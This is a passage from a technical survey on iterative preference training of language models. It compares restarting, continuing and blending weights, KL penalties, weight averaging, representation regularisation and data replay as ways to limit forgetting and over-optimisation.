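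The experiment was also small, with only 160 preference pairs per round. Developers use far more and mix many kinds of request. More data could strengthen each round's effect, while more varied data could dilute any one trait. The finding that restarting limits accumulation is probably more general than the finding that continued DPO amplifies traits, since it holds whether what accumulates is good or bad.

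### The cost of restarting

For the same reason, restarting can prevent improvements from accumulating. If each round improves the model only slightly, a model that restarts every time may never get far from the original. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this limit, even though restarting gave their best results. The restarted model also has to relearn what earlier rounds taught it, which wastes computation.

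When each round restarts from the original model, the training data can preserve some of the progress from earlier rounds. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a method in which the latest model writes many solutions to mathematics or programming problems, a program discards the wrong ones, and the original model learns to imitate the rest. Better models solve more problems correctly, so later rounds have better data. With PaLM 2-L, accuracy on MATH reached 41.0% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%. These gains are small, but they suggest that earlier rounds can help a restarted model in a way that a larger first batch does not.

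The same work directly compares restarting with continuing, using a smaller PaLM 2 model trained on APPS, a dataset of programming problems. The two versions scored about the same on APPS, but the restarted one did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test it had not trained on. This comparison comes closer to measuring forgetting than the other two experiments do. However, the model was trained by imitation rather than on preferences, and HumanEval is quite similar to the training task.

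Restarting did not prevent all the damage from extra rounds. With APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the scores on APPS and HumanEval. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the dataset has only 2,342 training problems. Each restarted model trained on the same problems, with new solutions.

Restarting can even improve performance on the target task. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model self-trained from an SFT checkpoint reached, on average, only 96% of the performance of one self-trained from a base checkpoint. The paper attributes the gap to patterns the fine-tuned model had already learned.

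*RLoop* (2025) keeps more of the earlier progress. In each round, reinforcement learning starts from the current policy and produces a varied set of solutions. The developers then discard the resulting weights, return to the policy from the start of the round, and fine-tune it on the successful solutions. The next round starts from this fine-tuned policy, so progress from fine-tuning accumulates, while damage from reinforcement learning can carry over only through the solutions.

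All of these methods need a way to tell good responses from bad ones and a round of training strong enough for the model to learn what the data contain. In Roe and colleagues' restarted DPO runs, one round was usually too weak for this, and the preference pairs did not reflect response quality at all.

### When continuing works

Other experiments have continued from the latest weights for a long time without the failure that Wolf and colleagues saw. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run on reasoning problems in which scores on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped. The developers kept the policy's weights but reset the reference model and the optimiser's internal state, which made training stable again. They do the same when progress stalls and KL divergence jumps.

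Ackermann and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they used RLHF with a learned reward model. They found that moving the reference to the latest policy worked better than keeping it fixed with a weaker penalty. To test whether the moving reference helped only by gradually loosening the penalty, they kept the original reference and divided $\beta$ by the round number, which gives the same ideal policy as a moving reference. This schedule beat a constant $\beta$ but did not match the moving reference. They conclude that a moving reference helps by keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

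The penalty in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was too weak to keep the policy near any reference model, which may explain why continuing turned out so differently. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a version of PPO that continues from the latest policy and resets the reference each round comes close to the highest possible reward. The proof relies on a penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to its starting point throughout each round. The result applies only to the reward used in training, so it doesn't help if that reward is wrong.

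Developers can also correct the reward model before the policy changes too much. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides training into stages and retrains the reward model between them. The method needs no new judgements because it reuses the existing comparisons, giving more weight to those most relevant to the current policy. The policy then continues training from where it was. In the paper's illustration, ordinary PPO stops improving early, while the corrected version keeps improving.

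Continuing from the previous round's model is reasonable when each round is short or tightly constrained and developers can check true quality before starting the next one. Restarting from the original model is more useful when they cannot check this, because it limits the harm from a bad round that nobody noticed.

### Blending old and new weights

A compromise is to start each round partway between the old weights and the new ones. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use the formula

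$$\theta_{\mathrm{start}}^{\mathrm{next}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{trained}},$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{start}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}$ are the weights before and after a round. Setting $\eta=1$ continues from the trained model, and $\eta=0$ discards the round completely. They usually set $\eta$ to 0.3.

Moving a trained policy partway back toward its starting weights can be worthwhile because it can reduce drift proportionally more than reward. When Ramé and colleagues did this, the policy's KL divergence fell by a larger proportion than its reward did.

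Blending slows the drift but does not limit it. Suppose that every round moves the weights a distance of 1 in the same direction. After five rounds, a continued policy is 5 away from the original model. With $\eta=0.3$, the next starting point is 1.5 away, and it moves another 0.3 away after each further round. Blending the trained weights with the original model's weights instead would keep the starting point within 0.43 of the original model, no matter how many rounds followed. In practice, successive rounds do not all move the weights in the same direction, so the real distances would be smaller.

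Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds on Gemma 7B, a much larger model than the one in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. They compared the model from each round with Mixtral 8x7B on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where a positive score means that raters preferred Gemma. The scores for the five rounds, in order, were 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, so improvement stopped after the third. The procedure also averaged separately trained policies in every round, so these scores do not show how much the blended starting point contributed.

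Wolf and colleagues tested blended starting points in isolation. On average, the gold score improved steadily, unlike that of the continued policies, but it did not catch up with that of the restarted ones. Runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover, probably because the blend retained part of the damage. A full restart avoids this problem by removing a bad round from the weights, whether or not the developer has noticed it.

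*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) resets the model periodically during preference training instead of at the start of each round. The model's distance from its starting weights grew between resets and fell sharply at each one, whereas under standard DPO it kept growing. With resets, fewer neurons became dormant, meaning that their output hardly varied from token to token. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model remained better able to learn.

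Blended starting points worked considerably better when Wolf and colleagues used the larger reward model. A more accurate reward model makes each round less likely to over-optimise, so the blend retains less damage. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending could eventually match or overtake restarting because it keeps some progress from every round, but four rounds were too few to find out.

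## KL penalties and weight averaging against forgetting

Restarting and blending work by keeping the weights close to those of an earlier model. Both rest on an old idea from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. The idea is that a model forgets more the further it moves from its earlier state. Developers can measure this distance by the change in the model's weights, in its internal representations, or in the probabilities it gives to responses, and each measure suggests a different remedy.

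Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in 2017, uses the weights. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2,$$

where $\theta_{0,i}$ is the old value of weight $i$ and $F_i$, its Fisher information, is a measure of how strongly the model's predictions on the old task depend on it. Moving a weight with $F_i=100$ by 0.1 costs as much as moving a weight with $F_i=1$ by a whole unit. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, the penalty with $\lambda=1$ is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new models on the old task. A KL penalty skips the approximation and compares the probabilities directly, but in preference training it does so on the new prompts, because the old tasks are too numerous to list.

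### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested which kind of distance predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many models with different settings, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning, and kept those with the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on old ones. They measured the language model's performance on old tasks with six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval.

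With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose, but with SFT they fell. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. When the researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with larger models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off.

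To find out why, they needed hundreds of complete training runs, so they used a small image network. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and items of clothing. Then they trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for any even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how well a curve fitted to each measure of change explains the forgetting, with an $R^2$ of 1 being a perfect fit.

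| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information as in EWC | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Both directions of KL predicted forgetting much better than any measure of the weights did, even though KL was measured only on digits and forgetting only on clothing. The fit was looser in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 for forward KL.

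This partly answers the worry that DPO's loss has no term to keep the policy close to the reference on prompts outside the dataset. If drift on the training prompts goes along with damage elsewhere, limiting the drift should also limit the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues admit they cannot explain why the two go together.

### Why on-policy training moves the model less

A task usually has many perfect solutions, and some are closer to the original model than others. Suppose any even label is correct for an even digit, and the original model gives such a digit the label 2 with probability 0.3, the label 8 with probability 0.1, and odd labels with a total probability of 0.6. Reinforcement learning samples from these probabilities and rewards the correct labels. In the ideal case, it removes the odd labels and scales the other two up to 0.75 and 0.25. The reverse KL from the original model is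 then $-\log 0.4$, or 0.92 nats, the minimum for any policy that is always correct. SFT on data that labels every even digit 8 also produces a policy that is always correct, but its divergence is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved a general version, under assumptions that real networks do not meet exactly. They also checked that closeness to the original network, rather than reinforcement learning itself, reduces forgetting. When they computed the correct labels closest to the original network and used them for SFT, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning.

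Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another respect, since it can push down wrong answers as well as push up right ones. The researchers separated the two differences with four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from wrong answers too | Learns from right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | GRPO: little forgetting | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting |
| Fixed data from other models | SimPO: forgetting similar to SFT | SFT: heavy forgetting |

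REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by the response's reward. SimPO, a variant of DPO, trains on preference pairs. How much the model forgot depended on the source of the data, and the negative examples made little difference.

The SimPO result counts against preference training on fixed pairs, but it comes from one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, and SimPO has no reference model. DPO has one, and in CapTrack a single round of DPO on fixed pairs caused far less forgetting than SFT.

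### Cases where more divergence meant less forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU, or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. After each run, they tested the model on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

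On Countdown, SFT raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points, and the other tasks improved slightly. For their two smallest models, they also published the forward KL, estimated from 100 examples. Each cell gives the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points, with the KL in brackets. Self-SFT trains on correct answers that the original model wrote, while SFT trains on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

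| | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

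The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. That figure probably understates the link, because it pools tasks with very different KL values. In every row, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop.

Of the two kinds of SFT, the one that moved further from the original model forgot less in four of the six rows. Comparisons across tasks can be even less reliable: Qwen lost 14 points after a shift of 3 nats on MMLU and less than one point after a shift of 35 nats on Countdown. KL divergence on the training task therefore separates a gentle method from a rough one, but a developer could not use it to choose between two similar runs, or assume that a limit that is safe on one task is safe on another.

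### What this implies for iterative DPO

Neither paper tested iterative DPO, which falls between the two kinds of training they compared. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study methods that collect new data but train on slightly old samples.

At the first step of a round, iterative DPO is on-policy. If the reference is the current policy, every pair also has the same weight, and the update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down equally hard. Both responses are samples from the current policy, so this update is REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then changes during the round while the pairs stay the same. In the first worked example of a DPO loss, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 5. The policy would then write the chosen response about 7 times as often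 as when the developers collected the data, and the rejected one about 150 times less often. Further steps on that pair mostly push down a response the model now rarely gives.

Chen, Razin and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how old samples can be before training on them causes forgetting. They ran SFT on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using each model's own correct answers. Forgetting was severe when they sampled all the answers once from the original model and trained on them for two passes, but there was little or none when they sampled new answers before every pass. Resampling also left the models at least about as accurate on the target task as SFT on the larger model's answers did. Many developers make about one pass over their pairs in each round of iterative DPO, so they resample about as often as Chen, Razin and colleagues did in the runs with little or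 no forgetting.

Iterative DPO with pairs from the latest model should cause less forgetting than the same amount of DPO on a fixed dataset, and short rounds should be safer than long ones. But new samples alone do not prevent forgetting, since Mistral 7B under iterative DPO and Llama 2 70B under self-rewarding training both lost skills even though their pairs came from the latest model. One possible reason is likelihood displacement, which SFT on correct answers is not prone to.

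### Drift from one round to the next

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measured divergence and accuracy over two rounds of debate and training. In each round, several models debate a problem until they agree or take a vote, and one of them then trains on the result with GRPO, without an answer key. The trained model rejoins the debate for the next round. The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

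Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. Qwen 2.5 1.5B went from 62.8% to 73.1% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 55.9% on GSM-Plus, a harder version. In the second round it lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on GSM-Plus. Models above 7 billion parameters also fell, by an average of 0.9 points from their best round.

Sampling temperature strongly affected the smallest model. At a temperature of 1.0, the KL divergence between the first-round and second-round models was 0.37, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.0 points. At 0.4, the divergence was 0.19 and accuracy almost recovered. At zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, the divergence was 0.11 and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, Srivastava and colleagues therefore lower the temperature from 0.7 in the first round to 0.3 in later ones.

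They call the second-round decline catastrophic forgetting, but accuracy fell on the kind of problem they were training on, so the decline is closer to a failed round than to forgetting an old skill. The experiment also does not show that divergence caused the decline. A high temperature produces more mistakes in the debates, and the resulting bad labels could have separately increased the divergence and lowered the accuracy.

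Their tests on other subjects measure forgetting better, although they cover only one round. After training on GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B lost 1.6 points on ARC-Easy and 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge after training on GSM-Plus. Models with at least 7 billion parameters lost no more than 0.2 points on any of these tests.

The researchers also compared GRPO with DPO for the same number of steps. DPO moved the models further, with an average divergence of 0.43 against less than 0.24 for GRPO. It also improved GSM-Plus accuracy less than GRPO did. GRPO had an explicit KL penalty and took new samples during training, and either could explain its smaller drift.

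### What a KL penalty adds

If drift predicts forgetting, penalizing drift should reduce forgetting, but the on-policy experiments had hardly any forgetting to reduce. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs on language models. Chen, Razin and colleagues ran GRPO both with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and without a penalty. The two settings gave similar trade-offs between the target task and other tasks, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

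$\beta$ still matters in DPO despite these results, because DPO trains on old samples within each round, and on-policy sampling cannot limit the model's drift during that time.

The choice of reference model also matters more than one round's drift suggests. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. Suppose each round moves the policy 0.1 nats from the last one. If six rounds move it in the same direction, the policy ends up about 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 nats from the original model. If the directions are unrelated, the total is about 0.6 nats. Only a penalty measured from the original model differs between these two cases.

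*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a failure that KL penalties did not stop. Lin trained Qwen 2.5 7B on programming problems with REINFORCE, giving a reward of 1 to programs that passed the tests and 0 to the rest. In one run, the pass rate climbed from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin then ran three rounds of 50 steps, each starting from the previous round's weights. The table gives the highest pass rate in each round and the pass rate at the end of the round.

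| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% → 6% | 96% → 75% | 100% → 22% |
| KL penalty of 0.05 | 100% → 7% | 100% → 10% | 94% → 8% |
| KL penalty rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 0% |

Every run collapsed in the first round, and in later rounds the runs with a penalty ended lower than the one without. Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to the damaged version from the end of the previous round. This may explain the second and third rounds, but it cannot explain the first, when there was no damaged version yet.

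The type of failure is a better explanation. In over-optimisation, the policy finds a way to raise its reward, and a penalty on drift can offset that gain. Here the reward fell, so there was no gain to offset. Unstable updates could have caused the fall, and the REINFORCE used here did not subtract an average reward to stabilise them. The penalty was also only 0.05 per nat, so the policy could drift 20 nats before the penalty equalled the reward for a correct program.

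The end points are noisy as well. The run with a penalty of 0.05 finished its first round at 7% and began the second, from the same weights, at 56%. In a follow-up test, Lin trained for 20 more steps from a checkpoint at the peak of the long run and from one after the collapse. The run from the peak ended at 81% and the run from after the collapse ended at 0%, but they averaged 27% and 24% over the 20 steps. The experiment is good evidence that a pass rate can rise and then fall within a short run, but weaker evidence that penalties make things worse.

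Lin labels the 0.05 penalty "EWC", but it is an ordinary KL penalty with no Fisher information, so EWC proper remains untested here.

Stopping earlier worked better than the penalties. In chains of ten rounds with 20 steps each, Lin carried forward the best checkpoint from each round and let the next round run only three steps past the previous round's peak. The final pass rate averaged 22.2% over three runs, compared with 11.8% over five runs of plain REINFORCE. GRPO reached 20.7% without early stopping, but within each round it fell just as far from its peak. If these rates are comparable with the 25% at the start of the long run, no method left the model with a higher pass rate than it started with.

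### Weight averaging

The developer has to set the strength of a KL penalty before training, and a bad choice means training again. Weight averaging blends the weights from before and after preference training, giving the trained model a share $\alpha$, so the developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

Weight averaging can help because, by the same approximation as before, the gain in reward near the starting weights grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while KL divergence grows with $\alpha^2$. Going halfway back to the starting weights therefore keeps about half of the gain and a quarter of the divergence. If forgetting tracks divergence, averaging removes a larger share of the forgetting than of the gain.

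In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA 3B over repeated rounds to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote several responses to every prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the model learned to imitate it. As the reward rose over the rounds, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose and then fell.

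They compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, training only a small set of added weights, and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. All of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others across a range of settings. For PPO, they also compared averaging with KL penalties on the reward and reached a similar conclusion.

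A refinement uses a different $\alpha$ for different depths of the network. When Lin, Lin and colleagues averaged only the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that chat and translation draw on the same basic features of words, so that mixing two sets of these features helps both. Their full method divides the layers into three groups and searches for the three values with the highest reward, keeping the average $\alpha$ fixed. They applied it to two public models that other developers had trained with DPO:

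| | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| after averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| after averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The improvements are small, and the differences in win rate could be due to chance with 805 instructions, but nothing got worse. The paper recommends an average $\alpha$ of 0.2, which leaves only a fifth of the weight on the preference-trained model. It is surprising that so much of the benefit of DPO remains at that setting, and it is worth testing several values.

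Both Zephyr models had been through DPO only once. Over several rounds, a developer can average the weights at the end or, as in WARP, in every round. By the approximation above, WARP's usual setting of 30% keeps 30% of a round's gain and 9% of its divergence. But if later rounds keep pushing in the same direction, ten of these steps reach the same weights as three full rounds, with the same reward and divergence. Averaging in every round therefore helps only if it changes the course of training, for example because the later rounds have better rewards. Ramé and colleagues' scores measure preference, so they do not show how much the models forgot.

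Averaging the final model's weights with the original model's is simpler, but it shrinks every change by the same factor, so it cannot undo one bad round while keeping the others.

### Preserving internal representations

Tian and Long (2026), in *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization*, penalise changes inside the network. They studied self-distillation, which uses no preference pairs. The same model acts as a teacher, given a problem and a worked solution, and as a student, given only the problem. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's. They noticed that Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters later failed some problems they had solved earlier in training, even while average accuracy rose.

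For these problems, clusters in the model's internal representations had become less distinct. Their main penalty is

$$\big\|HH^\top-H_{\mathrm{ref}}H_{\mathrm{ref}}^\top\big\|_F^2,$$

where each row of $H$ is the representation of one token in a response, and $H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ holds the same tokens' representations in a frozen model. The entries of $HH^\top$ record how similar each token is to every other. The representations can all rotate together at no cost, but tokens that were far apart have to stay apart. A second term, built from $H^\top H$, is meant to stabilise the entropy of the output.

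The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics and then on tool use. Forgetting was measured as the drop in its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, after the tool-use training.

| Self-distillation method | Fall without the penalty | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| SDPO | 5.28 | 1.94 |
| RLSD | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| SRPO | 3.06 | 1.11 |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so even the largest improvement is a single problem. Tian and Long's explanation is also doubtful. They credit most of the benefit to the first penalty, but with that penalty alone, average accuracy on three competitions was 42.3%, slightly below the 42.9% of plain self-distillation. The second penalty alone reached 43.3%, and both together reached 44.5%.

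Other evidence also supports monitoring representations. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training changed the way their models arranged random Wikipedia paragraphs, with a score of 1 meaning no change. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while SFT models that had learned the new task equally well scored 0.56. Researchers could take a similar measurement after each round of preference training without knowing which skills are at risk.

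### The cost to diversity

On-policy sampling seems to protect old skills, but it can also speed up the loss of diversity. In Chen, He and colleagues' mathematical model, a larger share of on-policy samples can widen the best response's lead over other responses. Wu, Li and Liu found that answers became more alike while benchmark scores rose.

On-policy training can preserve old knowledge and still reduce diversity because the two effects concern different prompts. Chen, Razin and colleagues illustrate the preservation with a distribution that has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on samples from the distribution itself moved the second peak to its target and left the first almost untouched, whereas training on outside data drew probability away from the first. On-policy training also began to cause forgetting when the target was very far away. Loss of diversity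 is a narrowing of the second peak, which nothing in this illustration prevents.

KL divergence is a poor warning of such narrowing. Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem with equal probability, and after training it gives one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each. Its forward KL from the original is about 2.1 nats. Four of the six GRPO runs in the table above had a larger divergence, and their scores on other tasks fell by no more than 1.6 points. A developer who treats that much divergence as safe for old skills could miss a near-total collapse in the variety of answers to the training prompts.

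The same conflict arises in choosing a sampling temperature. Srivastava and colleagues lowered it in later rounds to limit drift, which also made the samples more alike. Tu and colleagues raised it in later rounds of DPO to keep the samples varied.

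## Replay of earlier data and fresh human data

KL penalties and weight averaging keep a model close to its earlier state without reusing the data it learned from. Developers can also use replay, which mixes data from earlier rounds or training stages into the current round, so that examples of old skills keep shaping the weights while training targets something else. Fresh human data are new responses or judgements from people, and they can teach the model things that no earlier stage covered.

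Suppose a chat model learned French in pretraining and is losing it over several rounds of preference training in English. Replaying French text should slow the loss and requires no new annotators. But suppose the latest round also taught the model to flatter its users. If the old comparisons contain no flattering responses, replaying them is unlikely to correct this, so people have to judge the model's current responses.

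### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

OpenAI set the early precedent for replay in preference training with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained with RLHF in 2022. RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, so the developers kept training on pretraining text at the same time. To the usual RLHF objective, they added

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

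which grows when the model assigns a higher probability to ordinary text. Unlike a KL penalty or DPO's NLL term, this term acts on everything in the pretraining sample, so the developer does not have to guess which skills are at risk. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the mixing reduced the benchmark losses without lowering human labelers' ratings, although some losses remained. The method requires access to pretraining data, which developers who build on another company's released model often lack.

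### Replaying preference pairs in DICE

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replay preference pairs. Their method, DICE, is a form of self-rewarding training that needs no grading prompt. It scores each response with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response's probability after the last round of training to its probability before. A response therefore scores highly if that round made it much more likely.

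In each round the current model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and DICE scores them with

$$r_t(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y|x)}-\alpha|y|,$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current model, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the one before it and $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. Without the length penalty, the highest-scoring response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-scoring one, so the researchers choose the $\alpha$ that brings this difference close to zero. The best and worst responses form a new pair. DPO then trains on a mixture of new pairs and pairs from the model's original DPO stage, with the previous round's model as both starting point and reference.

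The original pairs might matter because their labels have not been copied from one round to the next, as the reward is. If we ignore the length penalty and a round trains the policy to the optimum for a reward $r$, then $\pi_t\propto\pi_{t-1}\exp(r/\beta)$. The next round's reward is $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$, which equals $r$ plus a constant for each prompt. Ideally, then, every round repeats the preferences that the model learned in its original DPO stage. Real training copies the reward imperfectly, however, and the next round inherits the errors.

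Chen, Liu and colleagues tested DICE on Zephyr 7B β and a Llama 3 8B model, both already trained with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. They drew about 10,000 original pairs from UltraFeedback and trained on 9,600 pairs per round. UltraFeedback's judgements came from GPT-4, although the paper calls the original pairs human preferences, so the experiment tests replay rather than human data. The table gives win rates for different shares of original pairs, apparently from the better of two rounds. The AlpacaEval 2 rates are length-controlled.

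| Share of original pairs | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.9 | – | 17.9 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 13.4 |
| Zephyr, Arena-Hard | 17.6 | – | 16.1 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3, Arena-Hard | 39.1 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 27.4 | 24.5 |

The best replay share was 50% for Zephyr and 10% for Llama 3. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's better responses, which leave less to correct with the original pairs. Replay adds little for either model. On Arena-Hard, Zephyr gained 0.8 points, well within the 95% confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either way, and Llama 3 gained nothing. Zephyr also did worse with 25% replay than with none, which is hard to explain except as noise.

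The timing of Zephyr's gain is more encouraging, because if replay works by correcting errors that build up, its benefit should appear in later rounds. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 18.9% without replay and 19.0% with half the pairs replayed. With replay, it rose to 20.7% after the second round, while the run without replay apparently never exceeded its first-round score.

Too much replay was harmful. Zephyr's win rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6% after two rounds of training on the original pairs alone. Those pairs are off-policy, and the model had already trained on them.

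The paper presents replay as protection against catastrophic forgetting, but both benchmarks measure how much a judge likes the model's responses to user requests. Neither tests whether the model can still do arithmetic, recall facts or use the languages it knew. Yamamoto and Kawahara, who mixed general preference pairs into their training, came closer to testing forgetting because they tracked six standard benchmarks, though over only one preference stage.

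### The third-round drop and repeated prompts

When Chen, Liu and colleagues added a third round, the length-controlled win rate fell sharply for both models. It also fell in their version of ordinary self-rewarding training, in which the model grades its responses in writing.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr, written grades | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
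| Llama 3, DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3, written grades | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

They suspect the drop came from using the same prompts in every round, and suggest that new prompts might reduce it. *POET* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a system that uses DPO to train models to rewrite prompts for image generators. Its developers had about 60,000 training examples and used 10,000 per round. All their measures improved for six rounds, until they had used every example once. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined, while the match between text and image kept improving.

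Both cases fit the hypothesis, but neither compares repeated prompts with new ones in the same round. DICE also reused its prompts in the second round, when win rates were still rising. Wu and colleagues used new prompts in each round of iterative DPO on Mistral 7B, and their length-controlled win rate also fell in the third round. New prompts may help, but they won't correct a judge's consistent errors.

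### New annotations in Llama 3's six rounds

Meta collected new human judgements throughout the post-training of its Llama 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In each of six rounds, annotators chatted with several recent models trained on different data mixes or with different recipes. Two of the models responded to each prompt, and the annotator chose the better response and rated on a four-level scale how much better it was. Some annotators then edited the chosen response to improve it. Meta discarded pairs that received either of the two weakest ratings.

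As the models improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and focused them on areas where the models lagged. The annotations therefore tracked the models' current weaknesses, which replaying earlier data cannot do. About 82% of the comparisons covered general English, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use.

Meta also used the annotators' prompts for SFT. The best recent model generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. Meta added synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. It also kept using older data. The reward model trained on all suitable comparisons collected so far, and the final SFT mix repeated some high-quality sources several times.

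Most of the training data came from models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes several safeguards:

- Meta removed or rebalanced data with bad habits, such as too many emojis or repeated apologies.
- It scored examples for quality and difficulty and removed near-duplicates.
- During DPO, it left formatting tokens out of the loss and added an NLL term.
- It averaged the weights of models from different experiments at each stage.

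When Meta filtered its code data, it at first kept only responses that earlier Llama 3 models rated as both correct and well written. Benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed mostly hard problems. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest problems until they passed the filter.

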